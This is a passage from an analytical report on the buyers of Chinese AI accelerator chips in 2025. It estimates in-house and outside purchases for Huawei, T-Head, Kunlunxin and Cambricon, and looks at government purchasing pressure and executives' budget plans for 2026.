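- Pandaily's *Baidu Plans Spin-Off of Kunlunxin Chip Unit for Independent Hong Kong Listing* (2026) gives about 40%. 降噪NoNoise attributes a similar figure for 2025 revenue to investment bank data.
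- The Next Web (2026) reports that outside customers provided more than 50% of revenue in 2025.
- An article on the Chinese web portal NetEase contains both figures. Reuters' sources expected more than half of 2025 revenue to come from outside, while a later passage puts outside customers at about 40% of the business.

The higher figure seems to have started as a forecast, which The Next Web may have reported as an actual result. The Standard's *Baidu's AI chip arm Kunlunxin files confidentially for Hong Kong listing*, which carries Reuters' text, describes Kunlunxin as mainly supplying Baidu. That description better fits 40% of revenue coming from other customers. Baidu probably provided 50% to 60% of Kunlunxin's revenue in 2025, with the upper end more likely.

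The number of chips that outside customers bought depends on the price they paid. If they paid the same price per chip as Baidu, their 40% of revenue would mean they bought about 46,000 of the 116,000 chips. If they paid twice as much, they would have bought only 29,000.

More is known about Kunlunxin's outside customers than about those of the other three suppliers. In November 2025 Shen Dou, head of Baidu's cloud business, said Kunlunxin had about a hundred or more, including China Merchants Bank, China Southern Power Grid, the carmaker Geely and the phone maker vivo. He also mentioned a large internet company and a very large telecom operator, which 降噪NoNoise identifies as Tencent and China Mobile. *消息称百度旗下昆仑芯瞄准 500 亿美元估值，计划赴港 IPO* (杨, 2026) reports that a source for The Information also named Tencent as a customer.

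China Mobile's order, for more than 1 billion yuan of inference chips in 2025, is the only one with a published size. If Kunlunxin delivered all of the chips that year and its revenue was 3.5 billion yuan, the order made up at least 29% of revenue and more than half of outside sales. At the average price implied by IDC's count, about 30,000 yuan, the order would be for roughly 33,000 chips. The delivery dates are unknown, so some of those chips may belong in the 2026 figures.

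China Mobile is also not a fully independent customer. An investment company belonging to it joined Kunlunxin's funding round in July 2025, so China Mobile gains when Kunlunxin's sales grow. China Mobile is also state-owned and may have had policy reasons to choose a Chinese chip. Tencent's purchases are better evidence of the chip's quality, but their size is not public.

Baidu said in August 2026 that Kunlunxin had delivered several P800 clusters of around 10,000 cards or more since 2025, according to TMTPost. Deliveries ranged from a few dozen cards to tens of thousands, and the users were in the internet, finance, energy and manufacturing industries. Three clusters of 10,000 cards would equal about a quarter of IDC's 2025 count for Kunlunxin. Baidu did not say how many clusters there were, who owned them or when they were delivered.

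### T-Head's customers rent, Huawei's are mostly unnamed

Alibaba's management says outside customers use more than 60% of T-Head's chips, and Alibaba has since claimed hundreds of such customers. If the 60% also holds for 2025, outside customers used about 159,000 of the 265,000 units IDC counted, and Alibaba used the other 106,000.

Most of the outside customers did not buy a chip, however. 降噪NoNoise writes that T-Head reaches them mainly through Alibaba Cloud, which buys the chips and rents out their computing power. A customer who rents a T-Head server has chosen it over other servers, but can stop renting at short notice, and Alibaba loses money if the server then stands idle. Another customer may pay Alibaba for answers from an AI model without learning which chip produced them. Alibaba could reasonably call both outside customers, even though the second did not choose the chip.

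The number of customers also doesn't indicate how many chips each one uses. The clearest example among named customers is the state-owned telecom operator China Unicom, but no public contract price has been found.

Huawei has the widest range of buyers. It sells Ascend chips to state-backed computing centers, telecom operators and internet companies, and supplies its own cloud service. But it is not publicly traded and has not published a breakdown of who bought its 812,000 units.

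The best available numbers come from Bloomberg's sources, who in September 2025 expected about 100,000 of that year's 300,000 910C chips to go to Huawei's cloud unit and possibly some state-linked projects. That is a third of the 910Cs but 12% of IDC's total for Huawei. The share Huawei kept could be lower than 12% if some of the 100,000 went to state-linked projects, or higher if its cloud unit also took 910Bs.

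Huawei's chips have faced harder public tests from outside users than those of Alibaba's T-Head or Baidu's Kunlunxin. DeepSeek tried and failed to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, and the failure became public. A similar problem inside Alibaba or Baidu might never become known, so the lack of bad news about their chips is weak evidence that they are good.

Adding up the four suppliers' shipments gives a rough total for in-house purchases. The total counts all of T-Head's chips as bought by Alibaba Cloud, so it is slightly too high if China Unicom or others bought some directly.

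| Supplier | Units in 2025 | Bought within the group | H100-equivalents bought within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 812,000 | 0–100,000 | 0–77,000 |
| T-Head | 265,000 | up to 265,000 | up to 40,000 |
| Kunlunxin | 116,000 | 58,000–70,000 | 7,500–9,000 |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | none | none |
| Total | 1,309,000 | about 320,000–435,000 | about 48,000–126,000 |

Excluding in-house purchases would cut the number of Chinese chips shipped by 25% to 33% but their total computing power by only 8% to 20%, because T-Head's and Kunlunxin's chips are weaker than Huawei's.

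Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, reports TrendForce's estimate that chips designed by Chinese internet companies made up 20% of China's AI server market in 2025, and its forecast of 23% for 2026. This category is based on who designed the chip, so its share is not a measure of in-house use. It includes a Kunlunxin card in a China Mobile data center, for example, but not a Cambricon card at ByteDance.

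### How the government steers buyers

Press reports describe three kinds of Chinese government pressure. No published text of any of them has been found, so it is unclear exactly whom they bind and what exceptions they allow.

Beijing has urged Chinese technology companies not to use Nvidia's H20, according to *Chinese companies are ditching Nvidia's advanced accelerators for domestic AI suppliers* (Gao, 2026), a Bloomberg article that Fortune also carried. Nvidia's revenue under its H20 licenses was only about $60 million, which suggests that many companies complied. Some may have had their own reasons for not buying the chip, such as waiting for a better one.

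Gao reported in July 2026 that China plans to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($294 billion) on data centers over the next five years, with Chinese companies required to supply at least 80% of core technologies such as chips. The plan is too recent to explain the 2025 shipments. As a rough example of what it could mean for chipmakers, if accelerators took a quarter of the money and 80% of that went to Chinese suppliers, those suppliers would receive about 80 billion yuan ($12 billion) a year, as much as Huawei expects to earn from AI chips in 2026.

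In their Reuters story, Pan and Chen also mention official directives to buy Chinese chips. These could have affected 2025 shipments, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the American export controls, which would also have brought Chinese suppliers customers. The United States blocked the H20 from April to July, and Chinese officials began discouraging its purchase almost as soon as the licenses arrived.

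Quarterly figures don't settle the question either. Huawei shipped more in the second half of the year, when the pressure against the H20 began, but it had also just solved some of its production problems. Cambricon's estimated sales hardly changed from the second quarter to the fourth. If the government's guidance did send it many new buyers, it couldn't supply them right away. In a shortage, policy may have more effect on who gets the chips and how much they pay than on how many ship.

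A formal ban would also support future demand more reliably than informal pressure, which officials can relax without changing any rule. ByteDance and Tencent received H200s in August 2026 despite the campaign for Chinese chips.

### What buyers wanted in 2026

On 7 July 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence published a survey of 60 executives at Chinese software, finance, manufacturing and retail companies. They expected to spend 46% of their AI accelerator budgets on Chinese chips over the next 12 months, up from 30% at the time. If budgets stayed the same, spending on Chinese chips would rise by about half and spending on foreign chips would fall by 23%. Many of the executives were evaluating accelerators from Hygon and Cambricon.

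The 30% is a share of spending, and Nvidia's data center chips generally cost more than Chinese ones, so it is not comparable with the Chinese suppliers' 41% of units in IDC's 2025 figures. The sample is small, and Gao's description doesn't mention telecom operators or internet companies, which are among the largest buyers. The survey measures what executives expect to buy, which may differ from what they would prefer. It found that Nvidia's products remained popular and that Nvidia's share would shrink partly because H20s were becoming harder to find.

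The Associated Press reported in June 2026 that Chinese universities and big technology companies still wanted chips like Nvidia's H200, partly for research and development. A buyer can prefer Nvidia's chips for training while using Chinese chips for inference and spending more on them.

A large buyer might spread its orders among chipmakers. ByteDance, for example, was reportedly in talks to buy inference chips from Iluvatar CoreX and was evaluating Kunlunxin's processors, according to Reuters reporting cited in TrendForce's *Chinese Firms Reportedly Raise Domestic AI Chip Budget Share* (2026). Based on IDC's figures, Iluvatar CoreX shipped only about 50,000 units in all of 2025, so an order as large as the one from Cambricon's largest customer would increase its volume by more than half. For Kunlunxin, an order from ByteDance would matter more as proof that a direct competitor of Baidu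 accepts its chips. Neither the talks nor the evaluation should be included in a shipment count, because neither is a purchase.

Market forecasters expect a much faster shift than the executives' budgets suggest. The investment firm Bernstein expects Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market to fall from about 40% in 2025 to 8% in 2026, while Huawei's rises to about half. TrendForce expects the share of all foreign suppliers to fall from 34% to 21%. Both firms start from a much lower foreign share than IDC, which put Nvidia alone at 55% in 2025 and still at 34% in the first half of 2026. They probably measure the market differently from IDC, so combining their forecasts with IDC's figures would not show a reliable trend.

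The table below brings together what is known about the buyers of each supplier's 2025 chips.

| Supplier | In-house share | Largest known outside customer | Dependence on state buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | Unknown; at most 12% of units if only 910Cs went to its cloud | Unknown; no contract with a published size | Unknown; buyers include state computing centers and telecom operators |
| T-Head | Alibaba Cloud buys nearly all; outside customers use over 60%, according to Alibaba | China Unicom; size unknown | Unknown |
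| Kunlunxin | About 50–60% of revenue, from press reports | China Mobile; over 1 billion yuan ordered in 2025 | At least 29% of revenue if the China Mobile order fell entirely in 2025; otherwise unknown |
| Cambricon | None known | Unnamed; 1.70 billion yuan, or 26% of revenue | Unknown; internet companies appear to be the main users |
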